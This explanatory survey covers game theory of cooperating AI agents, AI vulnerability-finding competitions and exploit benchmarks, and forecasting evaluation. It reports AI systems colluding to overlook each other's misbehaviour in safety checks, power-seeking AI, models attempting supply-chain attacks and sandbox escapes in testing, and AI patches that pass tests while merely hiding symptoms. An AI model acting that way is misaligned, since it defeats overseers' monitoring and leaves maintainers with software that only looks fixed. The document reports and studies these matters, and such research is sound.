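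Some devices never get a patch. Schneier gives the example of internet-connected equipment with no security team behind it, including old control software in power grids and chemical plants. For these devices, L in the patch race has no upper limit. After two years, doubling the search rate raises the number of usable flaws from 384 to 625, and the number keeps rising after that. Filters that block an attack before it reaches the device could help, but they leave the flaw in place. Finding flaws in such equipment may do more harm than good if the flaws become public and nobody can replace the equipment.

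Attackers can also get in without using a software flaw, for instance by tricking an employee into giving away a password. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that experts at a July 2025 meeting expected more of this as AI made software easier to fix. A model that counts only software flaws would show this shift as a gain for defenders.

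In Lohn and Jackson's model of fraudulent emails, each message an attacker sends makes it more likely that somebody clicks, but also that somebody raises the alarm. With the click rates they assumed for ordinary messages, the attacker does best by sending 26, which gives a 28% chance of getting in unnoticed. If AI wrote messages as persuasive as those that people tailor to a particular victim, nine would be enough for an 84% chance. A detector that caught a quarter of these messages would bring the chance back to 28%, though Lohn and Jackson thought that detection rate might be too optimistic.

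## What game theory says about machines that cooperate

In the models of cyberattack, one side's gain is the other's loss, but most dealings between people, companies or AI systems leave room for both sides to gain. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when both will gain. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research programme to help people and machines find ways to benefit one another in these situations.

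The programme was partly a response to the neglect of games in which players share interests. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players have some interest in common. But many of AI's best-known successes came in chess, Go and two-player poker, where the players have no common interest. Dafoe and colleagues also found, in a rough count, that when machine-learning papers cited work on interacting agents, 10–15% of those citations went to games of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

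Cooperative AI research, unlike alignment research, takes each agent's goals as given. It studies what happens when two users, each with their own system, want different things.

### Four abilities

Agents first need to understand one another. Suppose two researchers want to collaborate. One wants to work only on problem C, while the other would work on either C or D as long as they do it together. If the second doesn't know what the first prefers, the second may choose D, and both will end up working alone. A self-driving car also needs to understand others, for example to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car.

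Sometimes understanding isn't enough and the agents also have to communicate. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a hare. In the paper's version, a shared stag is worth 1 to each hunter, a hare is worth 0, and hunting a stag alone is worth -1.2. A hunter should go for the stag only if the partner is at least 55% likely to do the same (1.2 ÷ 2.2). Saying "stag" beforehand can help them coordinate, since neither hunter gains by lying.

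When interests conflict, talk is less reliable and agents may need to make credible commitments. A driver in heavy traffic might let another car cut in front, but only if that car will move on to the next lane. Both drivers would gain if the second could credibly commit to moving on. People use contracts and deposits to make such commitments.

Institutions are the rules and customs that support the other three abilities. On early file-sharing networks, for example, some users refused to share files with people who offered none. Designers later built this custom into the software, which gave slower service to anyone who didn't contribute.

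### When it pays to keep cooperating

The standard example of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or betray, and each receives:

| | The other cooperates | The other betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Betray** | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player scores more by betraying (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other betrays). Two selfish players therefore get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Understanding the game better wouldn't help them, because both already know everything about it. But if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other has to choose between 3 and 1, and cooperates.

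Repeating the game can have the same effect. Suppose each player cooperates until the other betrays, and then betrays in every later round. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the player is impatient or the game may soon end. The two options are worth:

- cooperating for ever: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)
- betraying now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

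Cooperation pays at least as well if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to:

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

| Weight on the next round | Value of cooperating | Value of betraying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 |

The threat works only if the punishment reaches the betrayer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that people can easily create and delete AI agents, which gives others little reason to trust them. If a betrayer could escape punishment three times out of four by coming back under a new name, δ would have to be at least 0.8. The report suggests permanent identifiers for agents, which would bring the threshold back towards 0.5.

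The players also mustn't know when the game will end. If both know that round ten is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In this case, agents that reason further ahead may cooperate less.

Mistakes can also end cooperation. If there is a 1% chance in each round that somebody betrays by accident, cooperation under this threat has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 rounds. A milder strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Someone who betrays once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 immediately but loses 3 in the next round, so tit-for-tat deters this only if δ is at least two-thirds. After an accidental betrayal, two tit-for-tat players take turns betraying each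 other and average 2.5 a round, still much better than the 1 they would get if both betrayed every time.

### The same condition holds up a cartel

Now suppose the players are two shops selling the same product. If both charge a high price, each makes a profit of 3. A shop that undercuts its rival makes 5, and the rival makes 0. If both charge a low price, each makes 1. These are the same payoffs as before, so the threat of a permanent price war keeps both prices high when δ is at least 0.5.

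By cooperating, the shops together make 4 more than they would at low prices. Their customers lose at least that much, and more if some of them stop buying. The calculation leaves out everyone except the two players, so we can't use it to tell a useful agreement from a cartel.

Software can make the condition easier to meet. If a program checks the other shop's price every few minutes, a price cut brings in extra profit only until the next check. Rounds are then so close together that δ is nearly 1. A program that learns from its profits may find that price cuts are unprofitable, and so collude without anyone telling it to.

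There is some evidence that pricing algorithms collude in practice. Many German petrol stations adopted such algorithms from 2017. According to a study described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, this raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with some competition. The report describes this as strong evidence of collusion. That is a reasonable reading, although margins alone don't show whether the algorithms were punishing price cuts or had found some other way to charge more.

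Collusion could also undermine AI safety work. Many proposed safety methods use one AI system to check or challenge another. If the two systems interact often enough, each might gain by overlooking the other's misbehaviour. This would harm the developer, just as collusion between sellers harms customers.

### The case for treating this as safety research

Critch and Krueger (2020) made an early argument that AI safety needs to deal with many systems, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They expected that once one person or organisation could use a powerful AI system effectively, there would soon be more such systems and more people in control of them. The creators would have reason to sell copies, and other research groups would try to build their own. Outsiders would want a share of control, and the creators might disagree about what to do with the system.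 By early 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all announced AI agents, roughly as Critch and Krueger predicted.

The two ambulance dispatchers did badly although they had the same goal. Aligned agents with different goals face a further problem. If two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, each perfectly serving a different client, both will betray. Each client then gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both agents cooperated. Making the agents more loyal wouldn't help, because betraying gets an agent's own client more whatever the other agent does.

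It is less clear that researchers have to solve this in advance. Critch and Krueger described an optimistic view, on which people and institutions would work out how to use such systems safely once they existed. For example, governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. On the pessimistic view, technology can advance faster than the people in charge of it adapt, as when armies entered the First World War with machine guns and outdated tactics. Critch and Krueger didn't try to predict which view would prove right, and argued that preparing was wise either way. The ozone example is not very reassuring for AI, because 14 years is a very long time in that field.

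Hendrycks and Woodside also hoped that cooperating AI systems could restrain one that seeks power. To keep any single system from becoming stronger than all the others combined, they suggested tracking and regulating the supply of the specialised chips that AI runs on.

Systems that are together stronger than a power-seeking one may still fail to stop it. Suppose that five of ten systems must act together to stop it. Each system that acts loses 1 point, and success gives each of the ten 3 points. If exactly five act, none of them benefits from dropping out, because it would save 1 point but lose 3. If none act, none benefits from starting alone, because it would lose 1 point and achieve nothing. Both outcomes are stable, and the systems may need to communicate to get from inaction to joint action. The power-seeker could also break up a group of exactly five by offering one member more than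 2 points to stay out, which would be another case of collusion.

### Threats, cascades and general skill

The ability to commit also makes threats credible. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets 0. A driver who visibly locks the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, and so gains by committing first. But if both lock their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

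A credible commitment can do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, would work better if the hacker could guarantee to restore them. The report also describes Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders could no longer order one. It was supposed to deter an attack, but if a false alarm had triggered it, there would have been little chance of stopping the launch.

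Dafoe and colleagues suggested that researchers might favour commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, since people rarely consent to being threatened. Keeping a human in charge of the most dangerous decisions would help too. But human control can conflict with the purpose of a commitment, because others may believe the commitment only if nobody can cancel it.

They also argued more generally that widespread gains in cooperative skill probably do more good than harm. Gains in cooperation add up, whereas gains in coercion should largely cancel out if everyone makes them, much as two chess players who both train end up evenly matched. They thought that even destructive abilities often cancel out, and pointed out that nuclear weapons had made leaders more cautious. This part is less convincing, because the submarine incident of 1962 nearly led to the use of a nuclear weapon,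 and one failure of deterrence could outweigh decades of caution. The argument also depends on the gains being spread widely, whereas a few companies or governments might get the best agents first.

Commitments can also help failures spread between closely linked agents, because one agent's mistake may trigger a second agent's threat, which then triggers a third agent's. Built-in pauses can help prevent this. Exchanges temporarily halted trading during the Flash Crash, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that regulators could require similar stops for groups of AI agents whose behaviour goes outside set limits. Strategies more forgiving than permanent punishment would also help.

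Hendrycks and Woodside also warned that research on cooperation might simply make agents better at games. This would be a *capabilities externality*, a side effect of safety research that makes AI systems more capable in general. For example, an agent that learns to predict its partners can use the same skill to find people to exploit.

### Dispositions that help outsiders

They hoped to avoid this by giving agents built-in dispositions, such as helping strangers, returning favours and caring whether others achieve their goals. They argued that a disposition to help strangers does not make collusion easier, because collusion depends on a closed group. Collusion also tends to need secrecy, so work on making AI systems honest should discourage it.

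The two shops show why it matters whom an agent cares about. Suppose each shop values the other's profit at three-quarters of its own. Keeping the price high is then worth 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25, more than the 5 from undercutting. The shops no longer need the threat of a price war, and the cartel is more secure.

Now suppose that each shop gives its customers' losses the same weight, and that high prices cost the customers 6. High prices are then worth 5.25 − 0.75 × 6 = 0.75 to each shop, while low prices are worth 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75, so both shops prefer low prices. Concern for others therefore prevents collusion here only if it extends to people outside the deal.

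By this standard, returning favours looks like a doubtful item on Hendrycks and Woodside's list. Tit-for-tat players return favours, and doing so can hold a cartel together as well as a friendship. Helping strangers fits their argument much better.

A kind agent may also be easy to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that values the other player's payoff at three-quarters of its own will cooperate even with someone who always betrays it, and its client will get 0 every time. Clients might therefore prefer a more selfish agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that methods that depend on changing agents' goals are unlikely to work when self-interested companies develop the agents independently. Rules that apply to every developer might solve this, but the developers would need to cooperate on them.

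### Stable outcomes and the ones that machines reach

Game theory can show which outcomes are stable, meaning that no player gains by changing its behaviour alone. A game often has several stable outcomes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ above 0.5, lasting cooperation is stable, but so is endless betrayal, since a player who cooperates with a constant betrayer gets 0 instead of 1. The theory doesn't predict which of these outcomes AI systems will reach after training. Dafoe and colleagues thought that reaching cooperation would often be harder than maintaining it, because agents that have never cooperated have no experience of it working.

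Game theorists usually work out which outcomes are stable by assuming that players choose independently, but this may not hold for AI. Two copies of the same model will probably reason in the same way, so each might conclude that the other will make the same choice, and cooperate even in a single round. Some decision theorists think this reasoning is sound, while others reject it because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. If AI systems reason this way, copies of one model could cooperate without any threat or agreement, and copies that set prices for different shops could collude just as easily.

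Programs may also end up behaving in ways that aren't stable. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices for a biology textbook in response to each other until both prices reached about $24 million. Either seller would have done better to charge a normal price.

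## Competitions and benchmarks for AI that finds and repairs software flaws

Controlled tests can measure how well AI systems find software flaws and write fixes, whereas the models of cyberattack mostly rely on assumptions about how good each side's tools are. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues listed both finding and fixing flaws as research directions, along with the older approach of using ML to detect intruders and malicious programs.

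### Detecting attacks or removing flaws

Developers train a malware detector on many harmless and malicious programs, and it learns patterns that tell them apart. Attackers can then change their programs to avoid those patterns. Developers can make the detector harder to fool by stopping it from relying on certain patterns, but some of those patterns are useful, so the hardened detector makes more mistakes. Hoffman described this *accuracy–robustness trade-off* in a 2021 paper for CSET.

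Suppose a detector catches 98% of ordinary malicious programs but only 40% of those that attackers have disguised, while a hardened version catches 90% of both. The hardened version catches more overall if more than about 14% of malicious programs are disguised. The developers don't know that share in advance, and attackers have reason to disguise more programs once many people use the original detector.

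The trade-off is worse for antivirus software that keeps learning as new malware appears. If developers supervise it closely and harden it against deception, it becomes less accurate at detecting new malware. Hoffman recommended combining several detectors with safeguards that don't use ML. The paper predates today's language models, but the problem remains with better models because the opponent adapts.

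A detector has to recognise each new attack, whereas a correct patch stops every attack that depends on the flaw it fixes. Patches are also easier to check, because a computer can run the program before and after the change. But they don't protect against flaws that nobody has found or stop an intruder with a stolen password, so defenders still need detectors.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

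A *cyber reasoning system* finds and repairs flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares the code of seven such systems, which differ a lot in design but go through roughly the same steps. For example, one of them might examine a photo viewer that reserves space for a 32-letter camera name but never checks whether the name in a file is longer.

The system first looks for suspicious places in the code. It can fuzz the viewer on many processors at once, or have a language model read the code with older analysis tools. Many suspicions are false, so some systems combine votes from several tools and models to decide which ones to pursue.

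Next, the system must prove the flaw is real by producing an input that triggers it, such as a photo whose camera name has 40 letters. The test version of the viewer has extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. Five of the seven systems passed the language model's attempts to the fuzzer, which could vary an input that almost worked until it triggered the flaw.

A language model then writes a patch, using the crash report and a search of the code. The viewer might crash only when it displays the photo, long after it read the name, so a patch at the point of the crash could miss the mistake. Four of the systems therefore had a separate component that worked out the underlying cause before the patch was written.

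Finally, the system rebuilds the viewer, checks that the 40-letter name no longer crashes it, and usually runs the developers' tests to see whether everything else still works. If a check fails, the system tries again using a report of what went wrong. Two of the seven also fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes in case the flaw was only partly fixed.

Three systems sometimes wrote patches for flaws they couldn't trigger. This can help when a mistake is obvious but hard to reach, though the system can't directly check that the patch works. All three limited how many such patches they submitted.

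### The AI Cyber Challenge

The seven systems were the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won the AI Cyber Challenge, notes that the earlier contest used simplified programs on an artificial computer design. The new contest used real open-source software written in C and Java.

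The final in August 2025 lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models, and could not intervene once it began. The organisers planted 63 flaws in software from 24 open-source projects, including programs important to healthcare and infrastructure. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones, so that language models couldn't rely on memorised answers.

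Of the 48 scored tasks, 16 required searching a whole program, as developers might want to do before a new release. The other 32 focused on a recent change to the code. Eight of these contained no planted flaw, so a system could score on them only by finding a real one.

The scoring reflected how much work a correct answer would save developers:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw | 1 to 2 |
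| A patch that fixes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on another tool's bug report | 0.5 to 1 |
| A set of linked findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Proofs, patches and verdicts lost up to half their value if they came late. A team also lost points on a task if too many of its submissions were wrong, but this penalty was mild. A team that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

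According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws, which gave a discovery rate of 77%. It later corrected the count to 63, which matches Zhang and colleagues' figure and raises the rate to 86%. DARPA didn't explain the earlier count, but it may have included flaws in five projects that the organisers excluded from scoring because they lacked the small programs that fuzzers need to feed in inputs.

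The 43 patched flaws are 68% of the 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that the systems found. DARPA also incorrectly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found.

In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found only 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Better AI probably explains part of the improvement, but the organisers also changed the rules. In the semifinal, a system could score for a patch only after proving the flaw itself, which held back systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. The final dropped this requirement, used a more standard software setup and gave teams three practice rounds. The final's totals also count a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it, so they overstate what one system could do.

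The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs, along with 11 patches for such flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches, probably because they could study the complete competition database. Either count is small for so much code, but the discoveries show that the systems weren't limited to the kinds of flaws the organisers planted.

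### Reliability, difficulty and cost

Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung, won with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Two strong systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space when they built it for testing. Another system ran out of memory after producing more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which team had the best method for finding flaws.

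Many of the flaws were also fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, on the same programs. It triggered 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java). Java programs often need carefully structured inputs, which random changes rarely produce. The organisers made some of the C flaws easy to find because they wanted to test repair rather than discovery.

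More impressively, the finalists found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed. In 15 of these cases, they were examining a recent change, which gave them a strong hint about where to look. Zhang and colleagues attribute the success mostly to language models, which could work out the rules for a valid file from the code that reads it. The flaws the finalists still missed included some that required several steps of cryptographic calculation, where the models' small mistakes added up.

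The organisers counted exactly how many planted flaws the systems missed, and they also knew that the average cost per task was about $152. DARPA compared this with the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison favours the AI systems, because companies pay the largest rewards for serious flaws that many people have failed to find, and the $152 presumably excludes the cost of the two years that the teams spent building the systems.

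### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A patch can stop the crash and pass all the developers' tests without fixing the flaw. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues asked two fairly simple AI tools to patch each of the 63 flaws, giving them an input that triggered it. The tools were Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and a basic agent that Team Atlanta had used in its system. Experts then read every patch that had passed the automatic checks.

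They judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches wrong (38%) and 26 of the other tool's 57 (46%). Some patches hid a symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds instead of correcting the mistake that caused it. Others blocked one route to the flaw but left another open. One patch to an image program stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, and another caused a memory leak.

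The best finalists did better. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the competition's organisers checked the submitted patches by hand. They accepted 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits'. A third team, Shellphish, had no patches rejected, perhaps because it filtered them strictly and submitted fewer. Two other teams had acceptance rates of 32% and 23%, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two tasks.

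Even a 20% error rate would be awkward in practice. If an AI system sends a project's maintainers 1,000 patches that pass every test, and 200 are wrong, the maintainers have to read all 1,000 to find the 200 unless they have another way to tell them apart. This review costs more than generating the patches. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, and checking them took an expert a week.

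### Separate scores for finding, exploiting and repairing

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that lets researchers compare AI models. Several now test the steps of finding and repairing flaws separately, but some quickly became too easy for newer models. *CyberGym* (2025) gave models descriptions of 1,507 past flaws in 188 projects and asked them to produce inputs that trigger those flaws. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had dropped it from its safety reports because the best models scored too close to the maximum. *BountyBench* covers finding, exploiting and repairing flaws, but it has only 40 tasks, each prepared by hand.

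*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark built from 920 past flaws in 139 projects. The easier version gives the model the crash report and an input that triggers the flaw, and asks only for a patch. The harder version gives it only the code, so the model must find a flaw, prove it exists and repair it. The model has 90 minutes and $10 for each task.

Models from late 2025 did well at repair alone but poorly at the whole process. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82% of the flaws when it had the triggering input, but completed the harder version only 19% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from 2026, scored 87% on repair alone and 66% on the harder version. Shi and colleagues tested the older models on a smaller set of 615 flaws, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement on the harder version is too large to be due only to the different test set.

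GPT-5.4 triggered a flaw in 67.9% of the tasks and produced a patch that passed the tests in 65.9%. It therefore patched about 97% of the flaws it found, compared with about 69% for the older GPT-5.2-Codex. However, these checks are automatic, and the experts' findings in the AI Cyber Challenge suggest that some of the patches would fail a careful reading. Shi and colleagues also found a small fraction of such shallow patches, and they recommend human review.

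A model tested on past flaws may remember the answers from its training data. To check for this, Shi and colleagues compared flaws that became public before and after each model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 19.4% on the earlier flaws and 18.8% on the later ones. An OpenAI model fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, but a difference of that size could be due to chance in a sample this small. The results are good evidence that memory is not the main reason for Claude's score, and weaker evidence of the same for the OpenAI model.

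The benchmark also covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs. These errors cause many serious vulnerabilities and are convenient to test because a program can be made to crash when they occur. Many mistakes in websites or access controls produce no crash.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the attacker's side by giving models 898 past flaws, each with an input that triggers it, and two hours to turn each flaw into an exploit that takes control of the program. With standard protections turned off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. The protections lowered the success rates substantially but not to zero. Defenders can also use models that write exploits to judge which flaws are dangerous enough to fix first.

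The two benchmarks are fairly comparable because both can start from an input that triggers the flaw, and both draw heavily on flaws that Google's fuzzing service found in open-source programs. GPT-5.4 repaired 87% of the flaws in one benchmark, but in the other it exploited only 38 of the 520 flaws in ordinary programs, about 7%. In spring 2026, then, a model given a triggering input was much more likely to produce a passable patch than a working attack.

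Attack scores have since risen quickly. ExploitBench, another benchmark from May 2026, uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for each stage of an attack, up to full control. Epoch AI, a research group, said that ExploitBench and ExploitGym still showed large differences between models when older tests no longer did. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 100% on ExploitBench, as Gooding (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

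Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that the model improved on its predecessors more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. In a test on about 830 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 79% of trials, about the same as two earlier models. But it reached the highest level of exploitation on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Claude Opus 5. In a test on known Firefox flaws, it produced a working exploit in 98% of trials, though the test left out some of the browser's protections. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the newer Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws.

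None of the four benchmarks in the Mythos 5.1 report scores repair. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools, has recently published repair scores. Its test asks a model to remove vulnerabilities from real code while keeping the program working. Endor Labs found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed the security checks (SecPass) on 19.0% of tasks and the function checks (FuncPass) on 59.8%. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that Fable 5.2 matched Fable 5.1 on security.

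| Task | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a flaw, given proof (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-5.2-Codex: 58.5% | GPT-5.4: 87.1% |
| Find, prove and repair a flaw (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-5.2-Codex: 20.7% | GPT-5.4: 65.9% |
| Remove vulnerabilities from real code (Endor Labs) | Fable 5: 19.0% | Fable 5.2: 36.9% |
| Find a flaw (Anthropic) | Mythos 5: 80.0% | Mythos 5.1: 78.7% |
| Exploit a flaw, given proof (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5.4: 6.0% | GPT-5.5: 13.4% |
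| Exploit a Firefox flaw (Anthropic) | Mythos 5: 88.4% | Mythos 5.1: 98.0% |

The rows use different tasks and conditions, so the most useful comparison is within each row. Even that comparison can mislead, because a model that already repairs 87% of flaws has little room to improve, and attack scores could rise faster just because they started lower. Endor Labs' much lower scores suggest that harder repair tasks are far from solved. Those scores may also understate what the underlying model can do, because Fable is the public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 passes requests that look like hacking to a weaker model, and that Fable 5 blocked defensive work more often than Fable 5.1 does. Part of the improvement since Fable 5 could therefore come from looser filters.

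By these figures, AI improved faster at exploiting flaws than at repairing them during 2026, but the evidence on repair is thin. Testing the newest models without safeguards and having experts read the patches would resolve much of the uncertainty. This would cost more than testing attacks, because a computer can confirm that an attack worked but can't reliably confirm that a patch is correct.

### From a test to a repaired computer

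Some tests now come closer to real conditions. For AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers built a simulated company network without deliberately including a way in, and had its security design reviewed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke in on all 12 attempts. For attack, this weakens the objection that AI succeeds only against planted flaws. The closest equivalent for defence is a search for flaws in software in everyday use, such as the one Anthropic's partners carried out in Project Glasswing.

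The AI Cyber Challenge gave competing systems prepared software, large computing budgets and judges who read every patch. Volunteers who maintain open-source programs may have none of these. All seven teams agreed to publish their systems, and DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for putting them to use in critical software. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the systems ran on large groups of rented machines, and that small teams need cheap versions that run on one computer.

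The competition did not require patches to reach users. With the installation times that Lohn and Jackson used, cutting the time to write a patch from a month to 45 minutes would shorten a typical system's wait for it only from about 130 days to about 100.

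## Tests of AI forecasting against events that have happened

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge knew the correct answers in advance because they had planted the flaws themselves. Forecasting researchers have to wait for events to happen. Even then, they can learn little from a single result, since a forecast of a 70% chance of rain may still have been a good one if the day stays dry. Researchers therefore score many forecasts and compare the averages.

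### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the *Brier score*. If p is the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is:

(p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better by always saying 50%.

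Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by reporting 70%, but a worse 0.25 by reporting 90%. Simple accuracy, the share of events that a forecaster puts on the right side of 50%, doesn't give this incentive because it counts 51% and 99% the same.

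Differences between good forecasters are often small. The company Good Judgment sells the forecasts of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the superforecasters' average score on 16 races was 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket, a site where people trade bets on events and the price serves as a forecast. Lower scores are better, and both figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still counting votes. About two-fifths of the gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%.

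A good Brier score requires more than calibration. Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, five of which happen:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happened | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 | Yes | 0.25 |
| B | 80% for five, 20% for five | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | Yes | 0.16 |
| C | 70% for five, 30% for five | 5 of 5, 0 of 5 | No | 0.09 |

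A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one event from another. C is too cautious but separates the events perfectly, which makes it the most useful of the three. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else is badly calibrated but much more informative. The second forecast's Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

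### The first tests of language models

Hendrycks and Steinhardt helped build a test of the kind they had proposed in 2021. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou et al., 2022) introduced Autocast, a dataset of thousands of questions from forecasting tournaments and a news archive sorted by date. Zou and colleagues used it to run a *backtest*, in which a model forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. The best model got about 65% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 92% for the human crowd. Larger models and models that received relevant news did better.

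Two years later, the gap between AI and human forecasters was much smaller. Halawi and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system around GPT-4 that searched for news, reasoned about each question several times and combined the results. Its average Brier score on 914 questions was 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowds on the forecasting sites.

### How a current system makes a forecast

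In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system put the probability at 7% and cited 212 sources. It took five minutes and cost $8.

Such systems usually start by searching for information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how the system from the company Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for them, and discards old or irrelevant results. For the question about colds, the useful facts included the number of viruses that cause them (more than 200) and the time it would take to develop and approve a treatment.

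Several models then make their own estimates. Metaculus, a forecasting site that also runs tournaments for AI systems, gives its own bots fixed instructions for this step. The model first writes down how much time is left and what would happen if nothing changed. It then describes one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The instructions include a reminder to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

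Next, the system combines the estimates. Suppose three models say 60%, 70% and 80%, and the event happens. Their separate Brier scores average 0.097, but their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The general rule is:

score of the average forecast = average score − variance of the forecasts

The variance measures how much the models disagree, so combining them helps most when they make different mistakes and can't correct a mistake they all share.

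Finally, the system may adjust the result. *Platt scaling* uses past forecasts to learn whether a system's probabilities are too close to 50% or too far from it. If they are too close, for example, it might raise the odds to the power of 1.5, which turns a forecast of 70% into 78%. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that Platt scaling made the Brier score of a system built on GPT-5.1 about 2% worse, while averaging ten runs of the same system made it about 7% better. Cassi has another language model read the reasoning behind the estimates and give the final forecast.

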